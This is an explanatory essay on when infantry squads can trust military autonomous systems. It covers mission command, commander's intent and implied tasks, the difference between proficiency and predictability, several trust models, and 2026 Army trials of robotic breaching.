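# Proficiency and Predictability as Conditions for Trusting Military Autonomous Systems

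## Orders, intent and machines in an infantry squad

A military autonomous system is a robot, vehicle, aircraft or computer program that does at least part of its work without a person steering every action. Armies are now trying out such machines with small units of infantry, soldiers who fight on foot and depend on one another for their lives. A machine that scouts ahead of them or carries their ammunition becomes one more thing they depend on, so it is important to know when they should trust it. To trust it means, roughly, to accept being vulnerable to what it does. At least two conditions seem necessary. The machine must do its tasks well (proficiency), and its teammates must be able to foresee what it will do (predictability).

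Proficiency and predictability are harder for an autonomous system to achieve in an infantry squad than in a warehouse, because an order to a squad contains only a purpose and a few tasks, and the soldiers work out the rest.

### The squad and its orders

In the US Army, a rifle squad has nine soldiers: a squad leader and two fire teams of four. Each fire team has a team leader, an automatic rifleman who can sustain fire over an area, a grenadier and a rifleman. Three rifle squads, a weapons squad with machine guns and antitank missiles, and a small headquarters make up a platoon. Three platoons make up most of a company.

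Having two teams lets the squad shoot and move at the same time. One team fires at the enemy to keep them from firing back, while the other moves to a better position. On the move, a team's soldiers normally spread out in a wedge about ten metres apart, with the team leader at the point. Under the U.S. Army's *ATP 3-21.8* (2024), the manual for infantry platoons and squads, each soldier has an area to watch and cover with fire. These areas interlock so that somebody is looking in every direction. Soldiers have to keep their team leader in sight because the leader directs them partly by hand signals and partly by example.

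Orders reach the squad in a standard format of five paragraphs. Take a resupply run, with invented details:

| Paragraph | Contents | Resupply example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Enemy, friendly units, terrain, weather | 2nd Squad is holding a footbridge and will run out of water tonight. Rain has softened the lower track. |
| Mission | Who, what, when, where and why | 1st Squad delivers water and radio batteries to the footbridge by 18:00, so that 2nd Squad can hold it until morning. |
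| Execution | The plan, and each element's tasks | One team carries the load with a cargo robot. The other guards the route. |
| Sustainment | Supplies, transport, medical care | Collect the water from the company's supply point. |
| Command and signal | Who leads, and how to communicate | The squad leader travels with the robot. A green panel means that it is safe to approach. |

Immediately after a leader gives an order, subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief to restate the mission, the intent and their own tasks. The unit then rehearses, ideally at full speed and with full equipment. These steps catch misunderstandings while they are still easy to correct, and a machine that works from the same order needs some equivalent.

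### Mission command

An order in the five-paragraph format can be very detailed or very loose. The US Army prefers looser orders, under an approach called mission command, in which the superior states the purpose and the desired end state and the subordinate chooses the method. *ADP 6-0*, the Army's July 2019 doctrine publication on the subject, justifies this on the grounds that combat is chaotic, plans go out of date quickly, and no single person knows enough to make every important decision. If a route turns out to be impassable, or a unit uses up its supplies faster than expected, the leader on the spot often sees this first and should be able to act on it.

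The idea goes back to Prussia. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan remains certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He thought commanders should issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical detail to subordinates. In an American example, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman in April 1864, telling him to break up an opposing Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, but leaving the plan of campaign to him. Sherman replied with a specific plan, which showed Grant that Sherman had understood him.

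Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation. They then act on their own judgement, within the limits of the commander's intent, and report the change when they can. The Army calls this disciplined initiative and regards it as a duty. Before departing from the plan, a subordinate should consider whether the action serves the higher commander's purpose and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation.

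Commanders also vary how much latitude they allow. Breaching an obstacle requires tight control because several units must act in close sequence, while a pursuit allows much more freedom. Commanders delegate more to subordinates who have shown competence and whose judgement they trust. The Army therefore already ties freedom of action to demonstrated proficiency, but it wrote this rule for people, and whether the rule can extend to machines is disputed.

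Practice has not always matched the doctrine. Before the 2019 revision, General Townsend, then head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. A machine designed around the written doctrine may therefore join units that work rather differently.

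### Commander's intent and the tasks an order leaves out

Mission command relies on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that lets subordinates act without further orders. Under U.S. Army doctrine, a commander may add key tasks for the force as a whole. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* also allows for method, meaning how the commander expects to reach the end state. The Army wants the statement to be no longer than a brief paragraph and clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Platoon and squad leaders usually pass on the intent of the two commanders above them rather than write their own.

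In the resupply example, the water is meant to help 2nd Squad hold the bridge until morning. If the squad had moved 300 metres uphill to guard the bridge from a safer position, a soldier carrying the water would follow it there. A robot with only the bridge's coordinates would reach the bridge on time but fail to supply the squad.

Army planners distinguish specified tasks, which an order states, from implied tasks, which it does not state but which the unit must do to carry it out. Delivering water to the footbridge by 18:00 is a specified task. The U.S. Army manual gives the example of an order to seize a hill or other objective. If new intelligence shows that obstacles surround the objective, breaching them becomes an implied task. Leaders find implied tasks by studying the orders of higher headquarters, the enemy, the terrain, doctrine and history. For the resupply run, implied tasks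 would include securing the load, avoiding the soft lower track, and looking for the green panel before approaching armed soldiers at dusk.

These omissions are deliberate. Army doctrine tells commanders never to repeat standard procedures, or anything else the force commonly understands, in a mission order. This keeps orders short enough to use, but it also means that an order can be excellent by the Army's standards and still lack most of what a machine would need, because soldiers learn the missing part in their shared training.

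Other aims are too small for any leader to list, even with plenty of time. The cargo robot should halt when the squad halts, stay out of the areas that soldiers are covering with their weapons, and avoid parking in the only good cover. A "micro-objective" is a small, unstated goal that a machine must infer and meet to serve the commander's intent. The term covers both implied tasks and the moment-to-moment aims beneath them. It is not established in military doctrine, where the closest concept is the implied task. The two differ mainly in timing, because leaders work out most implied tasks beforehand, with a map, whereas many micro-objectives appear and expire within seconds.

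### Remote control, automation and autonomy

For a long time, a human operator did all of this inferring for the machine. Vergun (2016) reported for the Army's news service, in *Advances in robotics could mean robot teammates for Soldiers*, that the unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles the Army was then using required an operator.

A remote-controlled machine has motors and sensors, but a person directs each movement. An automated machine carries out a fixed routine, such as driving through a list of map points or returning to its start when the radio link drops. An autonomous machine chooses its own actions to reach a goal, based on what it senses, so it may take a route that nobody gave it. These are matters of degree. A vehicle that follows map points but steers around a fallen tree is between automated and autonomous, and a single machine can drive itself while a person makes every decision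 to fire.

More autonomy is not always better for a squad. In 2016 Joseph Conroy, an engineer at the Army Research Laboratory, told Vergun that there was a "sweet spot". The robot should be capable enough not to burden the soldier, and should have a specific set of behaviours that it could carry out reliably from the commander's intent with little guidance. Conroy also said care was needed to ensure that the vehicle did what the soldier or commander expected. His description includes both proficiency and predictability.

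Remote control, by contrast, works poorly for a squad under fire. A soldier steering a robot has both hands on a controller and both eyes on a screen, so they are not watching their assigned area, cannot shoot immediately, and may miss the team leader's signals. In a team of four, this removes a quarter of the lookout and leaves a gap in the all-round cover. The squad can accept this during a halt behind a wall, but not easily in a firefight, when a robot that fetches ammunition or looks around a corner would be most useful.

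The radio link is another weakness. Steering by camera needs a steady flow of video, and Vergun described vehicles that relied heavily on high-bandwidth radio and satellite positioning. The U.S. Army squad manual warns leaders that the enemy may target any transmission, and advises them to keep radio messages few and short and to prepare for jamming. A machine that needs constant video either gives away the squad's position or stops when the enemy jams the signal.

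Autonomy eases these problems, but soldiers still have to pay attention to the machines. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes a shift from flying individual drones by hand to supervising autonomous systems and checking AI-generated recommendations. Supervising a robot can take nearly as much attention as driving it. A soldier who cannot tell what the robot is about to do, or whether it will succeed, has to keep watching it and has little attention left for the squad.

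### Ground robots and drones in late 2026

Small drones have already reached ordinary US units. The 2024 manual includes a drone team in the rifle company, and leaders can use small drones to look over ground before they cross it. Under the Army's main operations manual, updated in March 2025, commanders should use sensors, unmanned systems or the smallest possible element to make contact with the enemy. Written guidance has lagged behind the equipment. According to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026), the service now gives soldiers new drones first and writes the doctrine from their experience. In March 2026 it had still not published its manual on the tactical use of small drones. This is a sensible way to keep up with a fast-moving technology, but it reduces predictability, since soldiers foresee each other's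 actions partly because they all learned the same procedures.

Reports from 2026 on US combat units' use of ground robots mostly describe trials, exercises and prototypes. Many of them concern breaching, which means opening a lane through mines, wire or other obstacles, often under fire. In June, Welch (2026) reported in *Preparing for the future fight* that a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division had carried out a robotic breach during a training rotation. The brigade's own commander judged the breach a success.

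The 20th Engineer Brigade ran a larger set of trials, called Project Sandhills, at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from 17 to 28 August 2026. Allums (2026), in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield*, gives the Army's account. ("Attritable" means cheap enough to lose.) Soldiers plotted digital routes and sent out Ford F-250 trucks, which drove to the obstacle and breached it. One of the explosive devices was a line charge, a long hose of explosive slurry that clears a path when it detonates. Another truck carried a turret that tracked enemy drones by sound and sight and shot them down within seconds, although a person had to authorise the shot. "Gone are the days of a soldier running with a grapnel hook," the brigade's commander, Colonel Jeff Burges, told reporters (Axios, *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"*, 2026).

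The trials show that trucks can take over a very dangerous job, at least on a range. They are weaker evidence about autonomy, because Allums calls the trucks "autonomous" in some places and "semi-autonomous" in others, and soldiers had chosen their routes in advance. Breaching is also one of the operations for which Army doctrine prescribes tight central control, so it requires less initiative than most squad tasks. The Army's account gives no failure rates, which makes proficiency hard to judge.

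Harper (2026), in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*, reported plans for a joint demonstration of ground vehicles in North Dakota in mid-October. Wider fielding is further off. In July the Army chose four companies to build prototypes of autonomous breaching systems, which it plans to assess in early 2027, according to Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*. In October the Army announced a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, whose priorities for acquisition and fielding by fiscal year 2028 include breaching, reconnaissance, and teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Oliverio also reports that two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that autonomy will change how a brigade fights only once the brigade has many such systems. If they are right, operating each machine by hand becomes even less practical.

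In October 2026 the Army inducted its first ten robotics technicians, warrant officers who program, build and repair robotic systems and advise commanders on using them. The job grew out of the special operations forces, which had decided that their soldiers already had too much to master. A senior warrant officer said robotics "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat" for a member of a special forces team (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) describes one course for soldiers who pilot and maintain drones, and a separate 18-week course, which graduated its first class in May, for those who take the systems apart and adapt them. A nine-soldier rifle squad has no position for either kind of specialist, so during a fight the riflemen will have to manage the squad's machines with whatever attention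 they can spare.

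## What proficiency and predictability mean, and whether they suffice for trust

A rifleman who can only glance at the squad's robot has to decide beforehand which jobs to leave to it. That decision depends on how well the robot does each job and how well the rifleman can predict its behaviour. People often confuse these two qualities with each other and with reliability.

### Proficiency, reliability and predictability

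Proficiency is how well a machine performs its tasks under stated conditions, measured against a standard. The conditions matter because a cargo robot that easily climbs a dry path may be useless on a wet one. The standard matters because a robot can fail at the same job in different ways. It can deliver water late, deliver it on time but spill half, or deliver all of it on time but so noisily that the enemy hears.

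Reliability is how consistently a machine succeeds at a task across repeated trials. If a robot completes 95 out of 100 runs to a footbridge, its reliability on that route is 95%. Reliability is only one part of proficiency, because if success just means reaching the footbridge, a robot that always arrives an hour late is perfectly reliable but not very proficient.

Predictability is how accurately teammates can foresee what a machine will do, including when it will fail. Unlike reliability, it depends on the observer. If a machine is 95% reliable, a soldier can expect about one failure in twenty runs, but can't tell from that figure which run will fail. If all the failures happen on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, a soldier who knows this can foresee nearly every one, while a soldier who doesn't will expect success every time and be wrong about once in twenty runs. High reliability therefore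 brings some predictability, since expecting success is nearly always right, but nobody is prepared when that expectation is wrong.

A machine can be predictable without being proficient. A small wheeled robot can't climb stairs, but a squad that knows this will carry it up or leave it at the bottom. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, the philosopher David Danks (2017) gives the example of his own computer, which he trusts because he knows how it will function, including when it will break down.

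A machine can also succeed in ways people don't expect. Danks mentions AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which won the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol partly through a move that no human player would have made. The surprise did no harm because AlphaGo had no teammates. In the resupply example, a robot might reach the footbridge faster by crossing the field that 2nd Squad's automatic rifleman is covering. Even if it arrives undamaged, the rifleman has to hold fire while it crosses, and someone has to work out in the dusk whether it is friendly.

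Such a robot is arguably not proficient, since staying out of fields of fire is one of its micro-objectives. If the standard for proficiency includes coordination with the squad, some kinds of unpredictability do count as poor performance. But no standard can list every surprise that would disturb a soldier, so predictability still needs a separate assessment.

### When the less proficient machine is the better choice

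Warning of a failure can be worth more than a lower failure rate. Take two machines, with invented figures. Machine A fails in 5% of its jobs, and nobody can tell which. Machine B fails in 15%, but only in conditions that the soldiers know about, such as deep mud, and in those conditions they do the job themselves. An unwarned failure costs the squad 20 units of lost time and danger, and doing the job by hand costs 2. The average cost per job is then:

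- Machine A: 0.05 × 20 = 1.0
- Machine B: 0.15 × 2 = 0.3

Machine B fails three times as often as Machine A but costs less than a third as much. Given that difference in failure rates, Machine A is the better choice only when a failure without warning costs less than three times as much as the manual work, or less than 6 if the manual work costs 2.

These losses change with the situation. Under fire, doing the job by hand might mean a loss of 10 instead of 2. If the loss from an unwarned failure is still 20, Machine B's average loss is 1.5 per job and Machine A, at 1.0, is preferable. If the fighting also raises the loss from an unwarned failure above 30, Machine B is preferable again, so a squad could sensibly prefer different machines at different times on the same day.

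The example also assumes that soldiers recognise every condition in which Machine B fails. If they recognise only a share *w* of its failures beforehand, the cost per job becomes 0.15 × (2*w* + 20(1 − *w*)), which equals Machine A's 1.0 when *w* is about 0.74. Machine B is therefore worth choosing only if the squad can foresee at least roughly three-quarters of its failures. Excess caution adds much less to the cost than unforeseen failures do. Soldiers who aren't sure where the deep mud begins could do up to half of all jobs by hand before Machine B's cost per job reached Machine A's, as long as those jobs included all the ones Machine B would fail.

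Real machines probably fall somewhere between the two. In a study of the data autonomous systems depend on, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) warned that these systems may perform differently in conflict than in testing, because the data they collect in conflict may be incomplete or unlike the data used in development. It expects some failures to be both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. If so, a list of the conditions in which a machine fails will never be complete, and even a machine like B needs a backup plan.

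### Three accounts of what trust rests on

The calculation shows when a squad gains by relying on a machine, but relying on it is not quite the same as trusting it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a research review, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A soldier may trust a robot but have no time to set it up, or distrust it and use it anyway because the platoon leader insists.

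Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Lee and See call this the most widely accepted definition of trust, and it comes from research on people in companies. By this definition, a soldier who follows a robot with one thumb on the stop button is using it without trusting it much.

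Mayer and colleagues trace trustworthiness to three qualities:

- Ability is skill in a particular domain. A manager may trust an analyst with the figures but not with an important customer.
- Benevolence is how far the other party seems to want to do you good, apart from any self-interest.
- Integrity is how far the other party seems to follow principles that you find acceptable.

Each can vary separately. In one of their examples, an employee is deciding whether to tell a mentor about some mistakes. An able and honest mentor with no particular attachment to the employee might use the information in a way that helps the company but harms the employee.

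Proficiency corresponds closely to ability. Predictability, however, is not one of the three qualities, and Mayer and colleagues argue that it is not enough for trust. Their example is a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Because employees can predict this reaction, they become less willing to bring bad news. Mayer and colleagues add that people's good behaviour is sometimes predictable only because somebody is controlling them, and would stop if the control did. Similarly, a robot might broadcast its position by radio every minute, on schedule and without error. Soldiers could predict every transmission but would still rather leave the robot behind.

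The 1995 model applies only to parties that seem to act with a will of their own, which makes it an awkward fit for machines. Lee and See adapted it to automation by asking what kind of information a person's trust is based on:

- Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past. It includes reliability, predictability and ability.
- Process is how the automation works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
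- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended.

Proficiency and predictability mainly concern performance here, but the boundary between performance and process is not sharp. Lee and See sort the terms of earlier studies into their three categories and place one 1967 study's "predictability" under process. This makes sense because someone who understands how a machine works can predict what it will do in situations they have never seen it handle.

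Purpose is the hardest part to carry over from people to machines. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. They also cite research on personal relationships in which trust based on someone's motives was less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. If this holds for machines, a squad that knows only a robot's track record may stop using it after one bad failure.

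A third account deals directly with teams of people and robots. In *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023) propose assessing each teammate on capability (whether it is the most appropriate one for the task), predictability (whether its actions fit the situation and the team's goals and principles) and integrity (whether it is acting to support the team and those principles). Each member, human or robot, would continually update estimates of all three for every teammate.

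These estimates build on one another. An observer starts from a teammate's capability, adds the place and time, and infers how likely the teammate is to succeed. Hunt and colleagues call that likelihood predictability, so a robot that always gets stuck in the same mud would score low on predictability even though its failure is easy to foresee. Their definition of integrity also differs from the 1995 version, because it applies to each action rather than to a character. A "selfish" action is neutral if nobody else needed help, and counts against the robot if it could have helped a teammate instead. This lets one robot judge another without a theory of its mind.

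Trust in this scheme only has to be "satisficing", meaning high enough for the next part of the mission. A robot that people trust to search a corridor may need a better record before they let it approach a suspicious package. Hunt and colleagues proposed testing the idea on search missions with a team of two wheeled robots, a person in the field and a remote coordinator. The scheme is still more a framework for measurement than a finding about what makes teams work.

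| Account | Where proficiency fits | Where predictability fits | What the two conditions leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Not a component, though consistent behaviour affects judgements of integrity | Benevolence, and whether the other's principles are acceptable |
| Lee and See | Performance | Performance, with help from process | Purpose |
| Hunt and colleagues | Capability | Predictability, in the sense of likely success | Integrity |

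In all three accounts, trust depends not only on proficiency and predictability but also on whose interests the machine's behaviour serves. A machine cannot be kind, but its designers can give it goals that help or harm the soldiers beside it.

### Calibrated trust, overtrust and distrust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Overtrust leads people to rely on a machine when they shouldn't (misuse), and distrust leads them to reject one that would have helped (disuse). In one of their examples of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In an example of disuse, operators at some paper mills rejected automated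 controllers and lost much of the benefit.

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes the same two dangers in military teams. Too little trust in a capable machine wastes time and reduces efficiency, while too much trust in a limited or untested one leads to overreliance.

Trust that matches a machine's average reliability can still be wrong for a particular job. A soldier who is 85% confident in Machine B on every job has the overall figure right, but is overconfident in deep mud and too doubtful everywhere else. This soldier's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, meaning how closely trust follows the particular function in use and the conditions at that moment. Machine B saves the squad effort only if the soldiers' trust is specific. With Machine A, they have no differences between conditions to go by, so the best they can do is expect success, remember that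 one job in twenty will fail, and keep somebody ready to step in.

Trust may also begin before the evidence warrants it. In a study by Muir and Moray that Lee and See discuss, operators who had read a description of an automated system's purpose started out with a high level of faith in it, before they had seen much of its performance. A squad that is briefed on a new robot with no track record is in a similar position. A later section examines what soldiers' trust has followed in trials.

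### How adapting to new situations affects predictability

An automated robot that follows map points along the lower track will get stuck in the mud after rain, and every soldier who has watched it before can predict this. A robot that detects the soft ground and takes the ridge instead will deliver the water. The second robot is more proficient, but the soldiers at the bridge no longer know which direction it will come from.

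Danks argues that this is more than a temporary shortcoming. In Danks's reading, every definition of autonomy involves a system making substantive decisions of its own, so it can act differently than people expect. One reason to use such a system is that it may find a justifiable course of action that nobody had thought of. Michael Mayer's *Trusting machine intelligence* (2023), a study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, cites a 2016 military report that treats incomplete predictability as a characteristic of fully autonomous systems. Mayer also gives the civilian example of high-altitude balloons whose navigation software found unexpected ways to use the wind.

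Whether the two conditions conflict, however, depends largely on what the soldiers need to foresee. They may not care which trail the robot takes, provided that it always approaches from the friendly side and stops short of the green panel. If the designers fix those two rules but let the robot adapt its route, they keep most of the gain in proficiency and give up only predictability that the squad does not need. This becomes harder when one of the rules stops making sense, for example because the enemy now holds the friendly side. The robot will then fail if it follows the rule, and surprise the soldiers at a very bad moment if it does not.

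Adaptation can even help soldiers predict results. They can count on an adaptive robot to arrive in weather that might have stopped a non-adaptive one. But they know less about exactly how it will move, which matters most when they are close to it and armed.

### Predictability for the engineer and for the soldier

Whether a system is predictable depends on who is predicting it. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Arthur Holland Michel, 2020), UNIDIR's main study of the subject, starts from the common view that an AI system should do what we expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. It treats these requirements as two separate characteristics, predictability and understandability, and asks what level of each a given military use needs. That question had no settled answer, and *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's announcement of the study, said it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce such thresholds.

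People who form expectations about a machine may have very different information and time. An engineer has its software, its logs and a simulator, and can spend a week studying a single decision. Suppose that the cargo robot scores each possible route and takes the one with the lowest score. On Monday it turns right because the right-hand path scores 4.9 and the left-hand path 5.0. On Tuesday it turns left because wet leaves have raised the right-hand path's score to 5.1. The engineer can feed in the same sensor readings and get the same turn every time, but a soldier on the path, who can't see the scores, sees the robot change routes for no apparent reason.

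A system can also be predictable without being understandable. A robot that follows the team leader may run on a neural network whose individual decisions its own engineers cannot explain. If it has stayed five metres behind the leader through months of training, the soldiers will predict its behaviour quite well. But they are predicting from habit, which helps little in situations the training did not include. Understandability matters more there, because a soldier who knows why the robot keeps its distance has some basis for judging what it will do when the leader is wounded.

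Danks treats predictability as relative to what a person knows. In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, he says autonomous weapons are distinctive because their functioning is not entirely predictable "given the knowledge of the person deploying the system". Someone who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces does not know in advance how it will move through the room or whom it will treat as hostile. The robot's programmers might know more, but they are not present when it is used.

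A laboratory demonstration that a machine behaves consistently is weak evidence that a squad can predict what it will do. Soldiers also need answers in their own terms. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier driving in a convoy of partly unmanned trucks who needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. They suggest that developers plan from the beginning for such "what-if" questions and for answers in the operator's language.

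### Roff and Danks on tools and planning agents

Even knowing how a machine behaves from a soldier's perspective may not be enough for trust. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of military technology, and Danks make the best-known argument for this in *Trust but Verify* (2018). The article concerns autonomous weapons rather than cargo robots, but much of its reasoning applies to any machine that plans its own actions.

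Roff and Danks distinguish "thin" from "thick" trust in the slides for their talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. Thin trust rests on knowing *what* something will do, and works only in familiar conditions. Thick trust rests on knowing *why* it acts, and can extend to new situations.

Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment. A rifle jams only for mechanical reasons, so it is enough to know when it jams. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because conditions in battle change quickly and no training can cover them all. A soldier may not know exactly what a comrade will do when a plan collapses, but knows the comrade's values and habits of thought well enough to rely on the comrade's response. This kind of trust fits closely with mission command.

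Roff and Danks consider weapons that select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, respond to shifts in context and plan beyond the immediate goal. Such weapons can behave in new ways even in familiar conditions, so soldiers cannot predict them well enough for thin trust. Roff and Danks distinguish this "planning-autonomy" from learning, so the argument would apply even to a weapon whose software never changes after delivery.

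Soldiers also cannot have thick trust in a machine, because it has no human beliefs or desires for them to understand. People naturally read beliefs and desires into its behaviour anyway, and are likely to get them wrong. Danks gives the example of a ball rolling into the road. Human drivers slow down because a child may be running after it. A self-driving car might detect only an obstacle and swerve round it at full speed. Passengers who assumed the car understood the danger would be badly mistaken.

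Roff and Danks conclude that soldiers had no way to come to trust these weapons under the training and procurement practices of the time. Paradoxically, they write, "more autonomy ⇒ less trust". This claim concerns trust that soldiers have good reason to hold, and their actual trust may increase with autonomy. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*, a commentary from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that people already tend to overtrust highly complex systems and that greater sophistication could make this worse.

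Roff and Danks suggest three remedies, which they think might all be needed together:

- A specialised soldier could act as the machine's "handler", much as dog handlers do. This liaison soldier would know the machine far better than anyone else in the unit, and the others could partly trust the machine by trusting the handler.
- The whole unit could train with the machine, in basic training or on missions where little is at stake.
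- The military could change how it develops and buys such systems, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

Relying on a dedicated handler is difficult at squad level. A rifle squad has no position for a specialist, and if one of the riflemen becomes the handler, the squad loses most of its understanding of the machine when that person is hit. A software update could also make a handler's experience out of date overnight, which doesn't happen with dogs.

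Joint training seems more promising because it gives soldiers many chances to correct their guesses. But by Roff and Danks's own premise, training can't include every situation, so soldiers who only watch the machine perform will end up with thin trust. The exercises would have to show them why the machine made its choices, including the bad ones.

Official guidance has since partly reflected the third remedy. A British training card developed with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, connects the argument with the ministry's November 2024 directive on dependable AI. The directive requires suitably qualified staff and continuous assessment throughout a system's life, and emphasises explainable design. These measures should help soldiers understand their machines, but they don't by themselves create the personal familiarity that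 Roff and Danks think soldiers need.

### Whether the difference is only a matter of degree

The argument depends on a distinction between tools, for which predictability is enough, and planning agents, for which it is not. One objection is that few machines are clearly one or the other. UNIDIR (2023) describes autonomy as the freedom a system has in how it achieves its goals, and says it is not binary. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review of British policy, also calls autonomy a question of degree, depending on the relationship between operator and machine, the kinds of decision that people delegate and the maturity of the technology. Michael Mayer similarly describes a sliding scale. The autonomous trucks in the Army's 2026 breaching trials, which drove routes that soldiers had plotted, would be near the tool end.

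Danks accepts part of this reply, preferring in the interview with Increment to talk about a weapon's particular autonomous capabilities instead of calling the whole system autonomous. The reply counts against any fixed line beyond which predictability stops being enough. But there is still reason to want more than a track record, because the record covers fewer of the situations a machine will meet as its latitude grows.

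The argument works better when applied to one function at a time. When the cargo robot brakes for a fallen tree, the soldiers need to know only that it brakes. If nobody is at the footbridge when it arrives, it might wait, search or turn back, and there may be no similar past run to go by. The soldiers would then want to know which of its goals takes priority. If they know that staying hidden ranks above arriving on time, they can guess that it will wait under the trees while an enemy drone is overhead, even if they have never seen it do so.

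Knowing a machine's priorities is less than knowing its "values" in the human sense. It is also a way of predicting which goals the machine will pursue, rather than how it will move, and this raises a doubt about the contrast between thin and thick trust. On this view, Roff and Danks have shown that soldiers need a broader kind of predictability, based on understanding as well as past behaviour. That seems to be the most defensible version of their argument, and it asks for something that engineers could supply and soldiers could learn.

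It also has a weakness, as the example of the ball in the road shows. A passenger might know that the car ranks people's safety above everything else and still wrongly predict what it will do, because the car did not connect the ball with a child. Danks told Increment that AI developers are good at building systems that work in particular contexts, but that these systems are not necessarily good at recognising when the context has changed. So soldiers need to know what a machine can recognise as well as what it prioritises. What it can recognise is probably harder to teach, because the gaps in a machine's perception follow no human pattern.

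Hunt and colleagues think that people and robots can align their goals and legal principles, but doubt that anyone can codify social values clearly enough for a robot to apply them, so they would leave those values to humans. *Trust in AI*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, also requires less of the machine than Roff and Danks do. It argues that people can trust an AI system by holding expectations about its behaviour, without supposing that it has intentions or morals. But it does not consider performance and reliability sufficient, because commanders must also trust the purpose for which the military is using the system.

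Proficiency can cover some of this. If the standard for the resupply run includes not giving away the squad's position, the robot that broadcasts every minute fails it, regardless of whether the robot is benevolent. Proficiency and predictability are nearly sufficient for a routine task whose standard covers everything the squad cares about. They fall short when the standard omits something the squad cares about, which is more likely with looser orders and newer situations.

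That is a reason to limit what a machine is used for, but not necessarily to reject it. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, a 2024 article in the military ethics journal *Ethik und Militär*, argues that unreliability and unpredictability restrict how, when and where a force may use autonomous weapons, but don't support a blanket conclusion about all of them. A squad could let the same robot choose its own path behind friendly lines but make it follow a soldier when it is near the enemy.

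## Working out unstated tasks from an order

A cargo robot that is allowed to choose its own path still has to work out what the resupply order leaves unsaid. How well a machine infers these unstated tasks affects both its proficiency and its predictability, because it does the job badly if it overlooks a micro-objective and surprises the squad if it adds an aim that no soldier would have thought of.

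### From words to micro-objectives

A machine can get from an order to its micro-objectives in five steps, although real systems often merge or skip some of them.

The system first parses the order into a structured form with separate fields for the action, the load, the destination, the deadline and the purpose. The resupply order fills all of these, but it gives no route, no way of approaching the bridge and nothing to do after unloading. A parser should leave such fields blank, because guesses would be indistinguishable from the order's actual contents in later steps. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) describes a spacecraft planning system whose language model likewise fills in only what the operator's command supports.

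Next, the machine ties the words to objects and places, which researchers call grounding. It has to match "the footbridge" to one particular bridge on its map, and "2nd Squad" to a group of soldiers who may have moved since the leader gave the order. The machine then breaks the goal into subtasks, such as loading at the supply point, travelling, approaching and unloading. After that, it uses the commander's intent and the situation to add constraints on how to do them.

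Finally, the system checks the result with a human if it is unsure. Soldiers do this through a back-brief, in which subordinates explain to their commander how they plan to carry out an order. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a scenario in which a ground vehicle gives a back-brief to confirm the mission, its chosen route and the main constraints before evacuating a wounded soldier.

For the resupply run, the robot might arrive at these six micro-objectives:

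| Inferred micro-objective | Basis |
|---|---|
| Take the ridge path instead of the lower track | The order mentions that rain has softened the lower track |
| Stow the batteries where leaking water can't reach them | General knowledge about batteries |
| Stop short of the bridge until the green panel is showing | The order's paragraph on signals |
| Deliver to 2nd Squad's current position, even if it has moved uphill | The purpose of the mission |
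| After unloading, move under cover and off the path | A parked vehicle gives away the position and blocks the way |
| Switch on the lights at dusk so that 2nd Squad can recognise the robot | General knowledge about driving |

Switching on the lights would be wrong because it would show the enemy where 2nd Squad is. The idea is plausible because 2nd Squad needs to recognise whatever is approaching in the dusk, and using lights would be sensible on a public road. A soldier would reject it immediately, although nothing in the order rules it out.

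### What soldiers' intent contains beyond the commander's

The commander's intent supports only some of these inferences. Holder (2017), in *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, asked what else a robot would need to act on what a soldier wants. The study, for the Army Research Laboratory, combined a review of research with input from practitioners and did not test any robots. Holder concluded that an intent statement without background knowledge is not enough for people and would not be enough for robots.

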